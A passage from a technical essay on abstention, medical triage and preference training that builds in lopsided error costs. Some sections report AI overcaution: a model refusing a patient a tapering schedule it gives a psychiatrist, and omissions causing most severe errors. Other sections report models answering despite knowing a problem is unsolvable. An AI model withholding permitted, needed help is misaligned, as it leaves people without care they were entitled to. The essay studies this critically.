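Kirichenko and colleagues had found something similar in older models. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, on questions that called for it. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain. These are failures to act on missing information, though, and a model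 could overcome them without becoming more sensitive to the cost of being wrong.

### The newest models

None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives no points for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a score of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong. In an earlier version of the page, Fable 5.1 had 67% correct and a score of 43, which implies that about 24% were wrong.

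Halving the rate of wrong answers is a large improvement. But the test uses a cost ratio of 1, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident and doesn't show whether the model would abstain more if mistakes carried a larger penalty. At a cost ratio of 99, the same answers would lose about 11 points per question. This doesn't predict the loss on medical questions, because AA-Omniscience's questions are deliberately hard and Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it were told the penalty.

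### Is preference training to blame?

RiskEval, UtilityBench and the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues all test finished models that have been through several kinds of training. These tests can show that a model's cutoff is in the wrong place, but not which stage of training caused the error. Kumaran and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the differences they found between models come from human feedback or from something else.

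Some developers of open models publish a copy after each training stage, which gives partial evidence of how each stage affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these copies for one family, Tülu 3, and found that supervised fine-tuning and then DPO mostly improved abstention, while the later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers made it worse. The exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. On this evidence, preference training is not the main reason that models answer unanswerable questions, but the comparison provides little evidence about questions where the only problem is the cost of a mistake.

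*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports more mixed results for four open training recipes. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed, but scores under the stated penalty improved in all four. At a threshold of 75%, all four models already scored worse before preference optimization than they would have by always abstaining. The problem therefore predates that stage, though preference training could still be its source if the models learned it by imitating answers from other preference-trained models. Separating these causes would require testing copies of one model that differ only in their preference data at several penalties.

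## Is declining to answer the safe choice in medicine?

In the drug example, a refusal scores 0, which is reasonable if the patient can easily phone a pharmacist. But someone with chest pain who gets no useful answer may stay at home, and the harm can then be as great as if the assistant had told them not to worry. Emergency doctors have long weighed the risk of missing an emergency against the risk of a false alarm, so their field is a good place to test the assumption that declining does little harm.

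### Undertriage and overtriage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Undertriage is treating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, such as by sending the patient home. Overtriage is the reverse, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department. For injured patients, the decision is often whether to call out a trauma team, the specialists who meet the most serious cases on arrival. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines the undertriage rate as the share of severely injured patients who do not get the team, and the overtriage rate as the share of call-outs that are for patients without severe injuries.

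The American College of Surgeons accepts 5% undertriage and 25% to 35% overtriage for trauma patients, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. The Dutch limit for undertriage is 10%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* concludes that no inclusive trauma system meets either undertriage limit while keeping overtriage acceptable. Norwegian hospitals undertriaged 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) in 2023, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*.

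These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* counted 50 severely injured patients in Sweden who did not get a full team. They made up 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients, but 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who did not get a full team.

### From error targets to cost ratios

The limits of 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage only fix a point on a trade-off curve, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that surgeons consider undertriage seven times as bad as overtriage. Take 1,000 injured patients, 100 of them severely injured. A hospital that meets both limits exactly misses five severe cases and calls the team for 146 patients, 51 of them unnecessarily. Whether it should stop there depends on how many more unnecessary call-outs it would take to catch one of the remaining five. If it would take 20, stopping makes sense only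 if missing a severely injured patient is less bad than 20 unnecessary call-outs.

More generally, let $U$ be the number of severe cases missed and $O(U)$ the number of unnecessary call-outs needed to keep misses down to $U$. If each miss costs $c_U$ and each unnecessary call-out costs $c_O$, the total cost $c_U U + c_O\,O(U)$ is lowest where

$$-\frac{dO}{dU} = \frac{c_U}{c_O}$$

The cost ratio is therefore the slope of the curve at the chosen point, and the error rates alone do not reveal it.

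*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* gives figures for two possible changes to the call-out rules at a Swiss trauma centre. One rule calls the team for patients who score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Lowering the cutoff to 9 would avoid 28 unnecessary call-outs but miss 9 additional severe cases, or 3.1 call-outs avoided per missed case. Dropping a rule that covers all car and truck passengers would avoid 257 and miss 8, or 32 per missed case. A hospital that rejected the first change and accepted the second would be treating a missed severe case as between 3.1 and 32 times as bad as an unnecessary call-out. If it considered a missed case 99 times as bad, it should reject both changes.

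*Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a death rate of 30% among patients who met a call-out criterion but did not get the full team, and 21% among those who did. If the missing team caused the whole difference, 32 call-outs per missed patient would equal roughly 360 call-outs per death. That assumption is doubtful because the groups may have differed in other ways.

Two hospitals can meet the same 5% limit at points where their curves have different slopes, and so give the two errors different relative weights. A developer who copied the limit for a chatbot would have the same problem. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* concludes that the best tool depends on how common major trauma is and on the relative weight of the two errors. Yet *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of triage tools, found none with a stated target trade-off.

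### Harm from advice left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 electronic consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice, with ten variants of each. Three physicians per case rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, on a nine-point scale. Leaving out an action they considered appropriate is an error of omission, and recommending one they considered inappropriate is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

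Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, responses had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and wrong advice for the rest. A hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. An assistant that always declined would do just as badly.

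The 80% figure may overstate how much the omissions matter. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automatic grader often counted advice as missing when a response only implied it. A doctor reading the response might fill such gaps. The cases were also written ones, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm to patients. They chose their weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe errors to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights aren't measurements of harm either.

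Patients may get less complete advice than doctors do. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days' supply left and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five responses to the patient, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for tapering off the drug, but it gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked. The refusals still warned against stopping suddenly, listed danger signs and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. Ten days is too short for a safe taper, according to the test's reference answer, so a schedule would not have solved the problem either.

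Gringras compared 22 such pairs of questions across five models. Opus graded the responses on a scale from 0 to 4, and its scores for omission harm were 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors. The size of this gap is uncertain because Opus was also grading its own responses. Gemini 3 Flash, the other judge, put the gap at 0.22, with most of it coming from Llama 4 and almost none from Opus. Gemini also found no omission harm in 87% of the responses in which Opus found some. Gringras designed most of the scenarios to make the usual caution a mistake, so the results do not show how often caution is a mistake in ordinary use.

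Gringras suggests that training may penalise harmful statements heavily and harmful omissions hardly at all, which would make refusing the best policy. The data do not confirm this, since the gap was almost unrelated to how much safety training Gringras judged each model to have had. However, a comparison of only five models could easily miss a real relationship.

Two other tests grade answers to health questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of older models' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. OpenAI's HealthBench, developed with the help of 262 physicians, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores were about a third lower than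 average scores, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

### Do chatbots recognise urgency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could safely monitor at home, it recommended more care than necessary. Making it more cautious in all cases would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

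When the physicians accepted either of the two most urgent levels, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. An assistant that treated undertriage as the worse error would probably have favored the more urgent one.

The 52% undertriage rate comes from only four written cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A further 128 responses, about stroke and three other textbook emergencies, contained no undertriage.

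The undertriage rate also depends on the format of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. The rate was 17% with the original prompt, which asked for one of four letters. When they reworded the cases as patients' messages, it was 21% if the models had to answer with a single letter and 50% if they could answer in prose. Every prose answer counted as undertriage recommended same-day care, and most of the prose answers on these four cases included conditions for going to the emergency department. A clinician who reviewed two of the prose answers considered both safe.

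In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) found mainly overtriage. They tested 22 OpenAI models ten times on each of 45 cases based on real people's posts in an online community. The older o4-mini-high made 96 overtriage errors and 44 undertriage errors, whereas GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 216 overtriage errors and 1 undertriage error. GPT-5.2 therefore made 120 more overtriage errors and 43 fewer undertriage errors, or 2.8 extra overtriage errors for each undertriage error avoided. If an undertriage error is 99 times as bad as an overtriage error, GPT-5.2 is clearly the better choice, but it recognised only 1% of the cases in which the patient could stay at home. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous kind of undertriage.

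Kopka and colleagues found that asking a model ten times and taking the least urgent answer could raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points. But accuracy gives overstating urgency the same weight as understating it, and they warn that using this method with patients could miss emergencies.

### When the costly error is false reassurance

Consider a user whose symptoms have a 5% chance of being an emergency. Going to the emergency department is worth 0. Staying at home is worth +1 if there is no emergency, because it saves a trip, and −99 if there is one. If the assistant says that it is safe to wait, the user stays at home. If it says only that it can't give medical advice, 60% of users stay at home. It could also tell the user to go in now, or describe a check, such as whether they can finish a sentence without stopping for breath, and tell them to go in if they fail it. Assume that with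 the check, 98% of users with an emergency and 20% of the others go in.

| Response | Payoff if no emergency | Payoff if emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's safe to wait" | +1 | −99 | −4.0 |
| "I can't give medical advice" | +0.6 | −59.4 | −2.4 |
| "Go to the emergency department now" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Go now if this check goes badly" | +0.8 | −2.0 | +0.7 |

When the assistant declines to answer, users decide for themselves whether to wait or seek care. If those with an emergency are as likely to stay home as those without one, the expected value of declining lies between those of the two definite answers, so declining can never be better than both. The assistant should tell the user to seek care when the chance of an emergency is above 1% and say that waiting is safe when it is below 1%.

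The penalty for refusing in the earlier threshold formula therefore rises with the chance of an emergency. Declining loses 2.4 points relative to sending the user in when that chance is 5%, and 11.4 points when it is 20%. A fixed penalty, such as the 2 points that UtilityBench deducts for an unnecessary refusal, cannot reflect this increase.

Declining can still be better than sending everyone in if users are good judges of their own symptoms. In the example, it is better only if fewer than about 12% of people with an emergency would stay at home after a vague answer. This is plausible, since Kopka and colleagues note that laypeople generally recognise emergencies reliably.

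The conditional answer does best because it uses information that the user has and the assistant lacks. It remains better than sending everyone in as long as the check misses fewer than about 15% of emergencies. The wording has to be specific, because "see a doctor if you're worried" gives the user nothing to check. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, argues that safety depends on the concrete next action and not on general language about urgency.

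### The costs of too much caution

An unnecessary visit also takes up staff time that other patients need. If the delay does those patients 3 points of harm, the assistant should send the user in only when the chance of an emergency is above 3.9%, instead of 1%. Crowding matters even in trauma care, where missed cases can be fatal. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) describes the best balance between the two errors as unknown. *‘Endless variation on a theme’* cites economic evaluations that found highly sensitive triage is not worth its cost because it sends too many patients to major trauma centres unnecessarily.

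Constant warnings may also lose their effect. If an assistant warns 95% of users who have an emergency and 90% of those warned go in, about 86% get care. If it warned every user and people took the warnings less seriously as a result, the share of users with an emergency who got care might fall to 70%. Kopka and colleagues add that anxious users may increasingly seek reassurance, and that others may come to believe any minor symptom needs a doctor.

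There is little direct evidence of how patients respond. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews prospective studies with real patients. In one, 53% of people a COVID-19 tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit in the next 48 hours, though some may have recovered or found care elsewhere. In another, 60% of overtriaged users intended to follow the advice, so overtriage probably leads to unnecessary visits.

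Users who get no answer may turn to a worse source, such as a stranger on a forum. This is most likely for people who cannot or will not see a clinician. Nine of Gringras's scenarios involve such people, but the test ends with the assistant's response, so it does not show what they do next. They may also find a better source. For the patient running out of alprazolam, there is a free tapering manual written for patients.

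Few studies that use patient data test current chatbots. In 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used data from 37 emergency department patients and found triage unsafe for 41% of them with ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% with ChatGPT 4.0. Alamoudi and colleagues found only four studies that met their criteria. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, and none systematically measured harm to patients.

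## Can the preference data be made to carry the costs?

Once a developer has settled on a cost ratio, the most direct remedy is to build it into the reward model's training data. Developers have tried giving some comparisons more weight, recording how strongly a rater prefers the better response, asking what the difference is worth in money, and collecting separate judgements of harm. These methods have to pass a simple test that ordinary comparisons fail. Suppose the reward model can't tell a correct dose from a wrong one, and a confident answer is correct with probability $p$. The learned reward should favour answering only when $p$ is above 99%.

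### Weighting the comparisons

With ordinary comparisons, the answer beats a refusal with probability $p$, and training favours answering above 50%. Now give weight $w$ to every pair in which a wrong answer loses to declining, and weight 1 to every other pair. If $g$ is the reward gap between answering and declining, the average loss is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(g) - w(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is lowest where the upward push from correct answers balances the downward push from wrong ones:

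$$p\,\sigma(-g) = w(1-p)\,\sigma(g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log w$$

The gap is positive when $p > w/(1+w)$. This matches the correct threshold, $L/(1+L)$, when the weight $w$ equals the cost ratio $L$. With $w = 99$, the gap for an answer that is 95% likely to be correct falls from +2.9 to −1.7, so training favours declining. The same weights work in DPO, which uses the same loss.

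The weights correct the threshold but not the size of the gap. At 50% confidence the gap is −4.6, whereas answering loses 49 points on average. An assistant that has to balance performance on one prompt against performance on another would still give too little weight to the worst errors.

The extra weight has to go only on pairs in which a wrong answer loses. If a developer multiplies every medical comparison by 99, both terms of the loss function grow equally and the threshold for answering stays at 50%. But ordinary preference data records only that the refusal won. The rater may have rejected a wrong dose, or a correct one given in a patronising tone, so someone has to record why the answer lost.

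In those records, wrongly rejecting a correct answer does far more damage than missing a wrong one, because each mistaken rejection also counts 99 times. If raters miss a share $m$ of the wrong answers, the threshold becomes $1 - 1/(100(1-m))$ at a weight of 99. Missing 36% of errors therefore lowers it only from 99% to 98.4%, whereas without weights it would fall from 50% to 22%. If raters instead reject a share $f$ of correct answers, the weighted threshold is $0.99/(1-f)$. This reaches 100% when $f$ is only 1%, so training would never favour answering, however reliable the assistant.

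A developer could require a second pharmacist to confirm each error before giving it the extra weight. If each pharmacist wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject about one correct answer in 10,000. More real errors would be missed, but the threshold is much less sensitive to missed errors than to wrongly rejected answers.

### When a network can fit every pair

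The derivation assumes that the reward model must give one score to answers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A large network may memorise which training answers were wrong. It can then fit every label with or without weights, so the weights are not needed to decide between conflicting labels.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Byrd and Lipton found the same fading effect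 when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why weighting examples can fail to change what a model learns, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an intuitive explanation. A weight of 99 is equivalent to including the same example 99 times. If a straight line can separate two classes of points, long training with the logistic loss finds the line with the widest margin on either side. Copying a point doesn't move it, so the line stays the same.

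The shape of the loss explains why. Once a pair has a large gap $g$, its push on the model is about $w e^{-g}$, so a weight of 99 has the same effect as reducing the gap by $\log 99$, or 4.6. That matters a lot early in training, but less as the gaps grow. Wang and colleagues show that weights keep their effect if the loss falls more slowly, as a power of the gap instead of exponentially. With image classifiers, this slower loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. But in their theory of classes with unequal sizes, the best weight was near the cube of the usual one, so a developer who switched losses would have to find the right weight by experiment.

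Stopping training early or penalising large network parameters also preserves some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton object that this effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. A developer who sets $w = 99$ can't assume that the threshold is 99%, and has to test the reward model on fresh questions to find where it begins to prefer answering.

### Margins and graded labels

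Many raters already say how much better a response is, by choosing among phrases such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three ways in which developers have used these grades. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, used a margin loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In one version that Meta tried, it set the margin $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A "significantly better" response then needs a gap of 3 to reach the same loss as a "negligibly better" one with a gap of 0. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Another method treats the grades as probabilities that the preferred response is better, such as 95% for the strongest grade and 75% for "slightly better".

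Suppose raters call a correct dose slightly better than declining, and declining significantly better than a wrong dose. If the reward model can't tell the two doses apart, each method favours answering above the confidence level shown in the table.

| How training uses the labels | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 50% |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 57% |
| Probabilities of 75% and 95% | 64% |
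| Weights of 1 and 3 | 75% |
| Weights of 1 and 99 | 99% |

Larger margins don't solve the problem. At a gap of zero, a margin $m$ changes the push from one half to $\sigma(m)$, which can't exceed 1. Even with no margin for correct answers and a very large one for wrong answers, a wrong answer pushes at most twice as hard as a correct one, so the threshold can't rise above two thirds.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers come from intuition, and propose learning them from the data. Their model divides the possible reward gaps into bands, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries $\zeta_k$ together with the rewards. The probability that a rater gives grade $k$ or lower is $\sigma(\zeta_k - \text{gap})$. Training maximises the probability of the grades that raters gave.

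Compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same Llama model and HelpSteer2 comparisons, this method reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 433 to 282. The mean error margin, the amount by which the worse response outscored the better one, fell from 3.827 to 0.501, and the largest margin fell from about 20 to 2.5.

The 35% drop in errors is a real improvement, but the 87% drop in their size is hard to interpret because reward models' scores have no common unit. If two models made identical mistakes but one gave scores 7.6 times as large, its mean error margin would also be 7.6 times as large, which is the difference found here. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training pair in the correct band, multiplying its rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 reduces the loss. To stop this growth,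 they penalise large boundaries, which also holds down the rewards. The ordinary model had no such penalty. In their training runs with the penalty, average rewards settled between roughly −4 and 2, so an error of 20 was unlikely.

A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on pairs it ranks correctly. The raw scale of the rewards has little effect on the finished assistant, because a developer who multiplies all rewards by 7.6 can multiply the drift penalty $\beta$ by 7.6 and get the same result.

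The model with learned boundaries also predicts a rater's grade better than the older methods do. On 448 held-out comparisons, it chose the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. After the researchers fitted boundaries to the older methods' scores, those methods reached at most 16% and 49%. The new model's advantage in ranking responses is less consistent. Its main version had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of language model and dataset.

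The main limitation for lopsided costs is the raters' scale. "Significantly worse" is the lowest grade available, so a fatal dose and a rambling essay can both receive it. The learned boundaries reflect how raters use the grades, so a more dangerous drug wouldn't change them. With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for instance, the drug example has a threshold of 68%. The researchers' noise test suggests that ranking accuracy depends little on exact grades. When they randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, versus 84.3% with the original labels.

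### Asking what the better response is worth

Amounts of money have no upper limit, unlike grades on a rating scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements in a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Their raters reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer per comparison than an ordinary label. The figure is anecdotal, but even a much larger increase would be worthwhile if the labels supplied the missing information.

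The payments replace the logistic loss with a squared error. If a rater would pay $v$ to move from response $y$ to response $y'$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - v\big)^2$$

A squared error is lowest at the average. If a rater who can check the dose values a correct answer at +1 and a wrong one at −99, both relative to declining, the reward model learns a gap of

$$g = p - 99(1-p)$$

This equals the expected payoff, which is −4.0 at 95% confidence and becomes positive above 99%, even though the reward model still can't tell which doses are correct. Payments also help when the harm falls on a few people, as in the Pell Grant example, because an average, unlike a majority vote, reflects how much each user gains or loses.

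For training without a separate reward model, Whitfill and Slocum substitute the DPO expression for the reward gap:

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - v\right)^2$$

They call this cardinal DPO. On held-out comparisons, its squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower than that of ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the payments contain information beyond the order of the responses, although the comparison favours cardinal DPO because it is trained on this measure.

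In one experiment, the researchers tested whether the payments help to choose between whole assistants. They built pairs of assistants that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred assistant in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. The last two percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the rater was indifferent.

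In a second experiment, an existing reward model stood in for the raters. Cardinal DPO's mean reward was 50% higher than ordinary DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Because the reward model gave exact values, the result shows what cardinal labels can achieve when they are accurate.

The third experiment used the human payments to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

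| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as it should. But the gains were modest, and both models lost to GPT-4 on nearly all of the difficult chat prompts in Arena-Hard. The results also depended heavily on the drift penalty, $\beta$. Cardinal DPO's advantage in the payment-weighted measure was 4 points at the main setting and 28 points when $\beta$ was ten times smaller.

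None of these experiments tested rare, severe harm. Whitfill and Slocum print two comparisons, one drawn at random from those with high payments and one from those with low payments. The values are 6.34 and 0.13, a ratio of about 49, so raters can express large differences. But in the high-payment comparison, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Overall, the payments had fewer extreme values than Bradley-Terry assumes. This may be because ordinary chat data contain few dangerous mistakes, or because raters are reluctant to state very large sums.

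The question itself may also lead raters to understate such harm. Raters state what they would spend, which is limited by their budgets, but a wrong dose injures somebody else. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar, but preventing a stranger's overdose is very different from buying a better answer. If raters never name more than 10 times the value of a correct answer, the learned threshold cannot exceed 91%, however great the true harm.

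For harm to others, asking raters to compare outcomes with a reference improvement may work better than asking them for a price. Whitfill and Slocum tried a version in which one improvement counts as 1 and raters value everything else relative to it. A developer could ask how many patients would have to be spared a call to the pharmacist to make up for one overdose. The answer wouldn't depend on the rater's budget, but people may find the question no easier than naming a price.

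### A separate model of harm

Developers can also stop asking for a single judgement that combines usefulness and danger. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters to label each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then to rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the other judgements. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is

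$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if each response had been compared with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero.

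The labels therefore supply an absolute reference point, which comparisons lack. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly adds labels of good, normal and bad for general quality, because relative scores make it hard to set a threshold for acceptable responses. But a reference point doesn't determine the size of the costs, which still depends on how often raters agree, so an insulting response and one that recommends a lethal dose can get the same cost.

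The cost model also fails the drug-dose test when it can't distinguish wrong doses from right ones. If 5% of the answers are unsafe, the labels imply a cost of $\log(0.05/0.95)$, or −2.9, which counts as safe because the boundary is again at a 50% chance of being unsafe. Weighting the unsafe labels by 99 would add 4.6 to the cost and move the boundary to 1%, where it should be, so this method needs the weights too.

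Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, explain that such a rule is hard to enforce with a neural network because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

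The developer chooses the limit $d$. During training, an algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the average is below.

They applied the method three times in succession to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of responses that raters judged harmful on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model much more helpful. This is strong evidence that separate judgements can reduce frequent harms without making a model useless.

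A limit on average cost is less suited to rare harms because very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Suppose a better-informed cost model gives correct doses a cost of −5 and wrong doses a cost of +5. With $d = 0$, the assistant could get half the doses wrong and still meet the limit. To allow errors in only 1% of doses, the developer would have to set $d$ to 4.9, and a cost model with a different scale would need a different value. Once the assistant is safely within the limit, $\lambda$ can fall towards zero, and training then does little to discourage further errors, even though each one would still lose 99 points at a true cost ratio of 99.

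Dai and colleagues also tried fixing the weight $\lambda$ at seven values from 0.01 to 100. They concluded that values of 5 and above sacrificed too much helpfulness, and that the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than adjusting $\lambda$ during training. But they measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model to the original, which counts every harmful response equally, however severe the harm. A weight that looks too high on that measure might be right if some of the responses could kill someone.

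Later methods mostly keep the limit on average cost. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts it to DPO, and Wei and colleagues' version doesn't need a cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee the trained assistant will meet the limit, and proposes a method with probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees are useful, but they apply to the average of the learned costs, so they can't correct a cost model that gives insults and overdoses similar scores.

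### Labelling severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) records how severe a harm is, which a safe/unsafe label leaves out. The dataset has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, and people working with AI tools graded the unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-term, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm can seriously injure individuals and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and requires national or international resources.

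These definitions depend largely on how many people are affected, so a fatal dose for one patient would probably count as moderate. A developer of a medical assistant would need a different scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a scale that combines the severity of the worst outcome with its likelihood. This is closer to an expected cost, but the scale also has only four levels.

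Ji and colleagues used the severity labels to train a filter for unsafe conversations. It correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones. When they trained a cost model for reinforcement learning, they used the safe/unsafe label instead and left severity out of the loss. The model's costs still tended to rise with the severity that human raters assigned, so it had learned something about the order of severity. To get the ratios between the costs of different harms, a developer would have to decide how many minor harms equal one severe harm and weight the labels accordingly.

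### Whose numbers?

Each method requires somebody to choose a number. The developer chooses the weights, the margins and the limit on average cost, while raters choose the payments. UtilityBench took its ordering of costs from language models, but its designers still had to choose the scale. Measuring costs in money still leaves the developer to choose the raters. Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, at about 15 dollars an hour, and it isn't obvious that they were the right people to judge how bad an overdose is.

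Raters also disagree about simpler matters. On a small set of shared comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum's raters agreed roughly 67% of the time, and each comparison in the training data came from a single rater. In Safe RLHF, raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately than when they had to combine the two (61.65%), but about a third of the separate judgements still conflicted.

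Some of this disagreement is about the rules rather than the response. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF under a different safety policy, some labels flipped, mostly on borderline responses that stated potentially harmful facts neutrally. At a weight of 99, a change in the written policy could therefore turn an assistant that answers such questions into one that always declines.

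When raters disagree about the size of a harm, a developer can average their values, as with any other uncertainty about the cost ratio. But Whitfill and Slocum first divide each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation, to put everyone on the same scale. If a rater sees 999 ordinary comparisons worth 1 each, with either response equally likely to be the better one, and one dangerous comparison worth 99, the dangerous one more than triples the standard deviation. The rater's ordinary judgements then count for less than a third as much as those of a colleague who never saw it. Giving all raters a few of the same dangerous examples would reduce this problem.

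### How many dangerous examples are enough?

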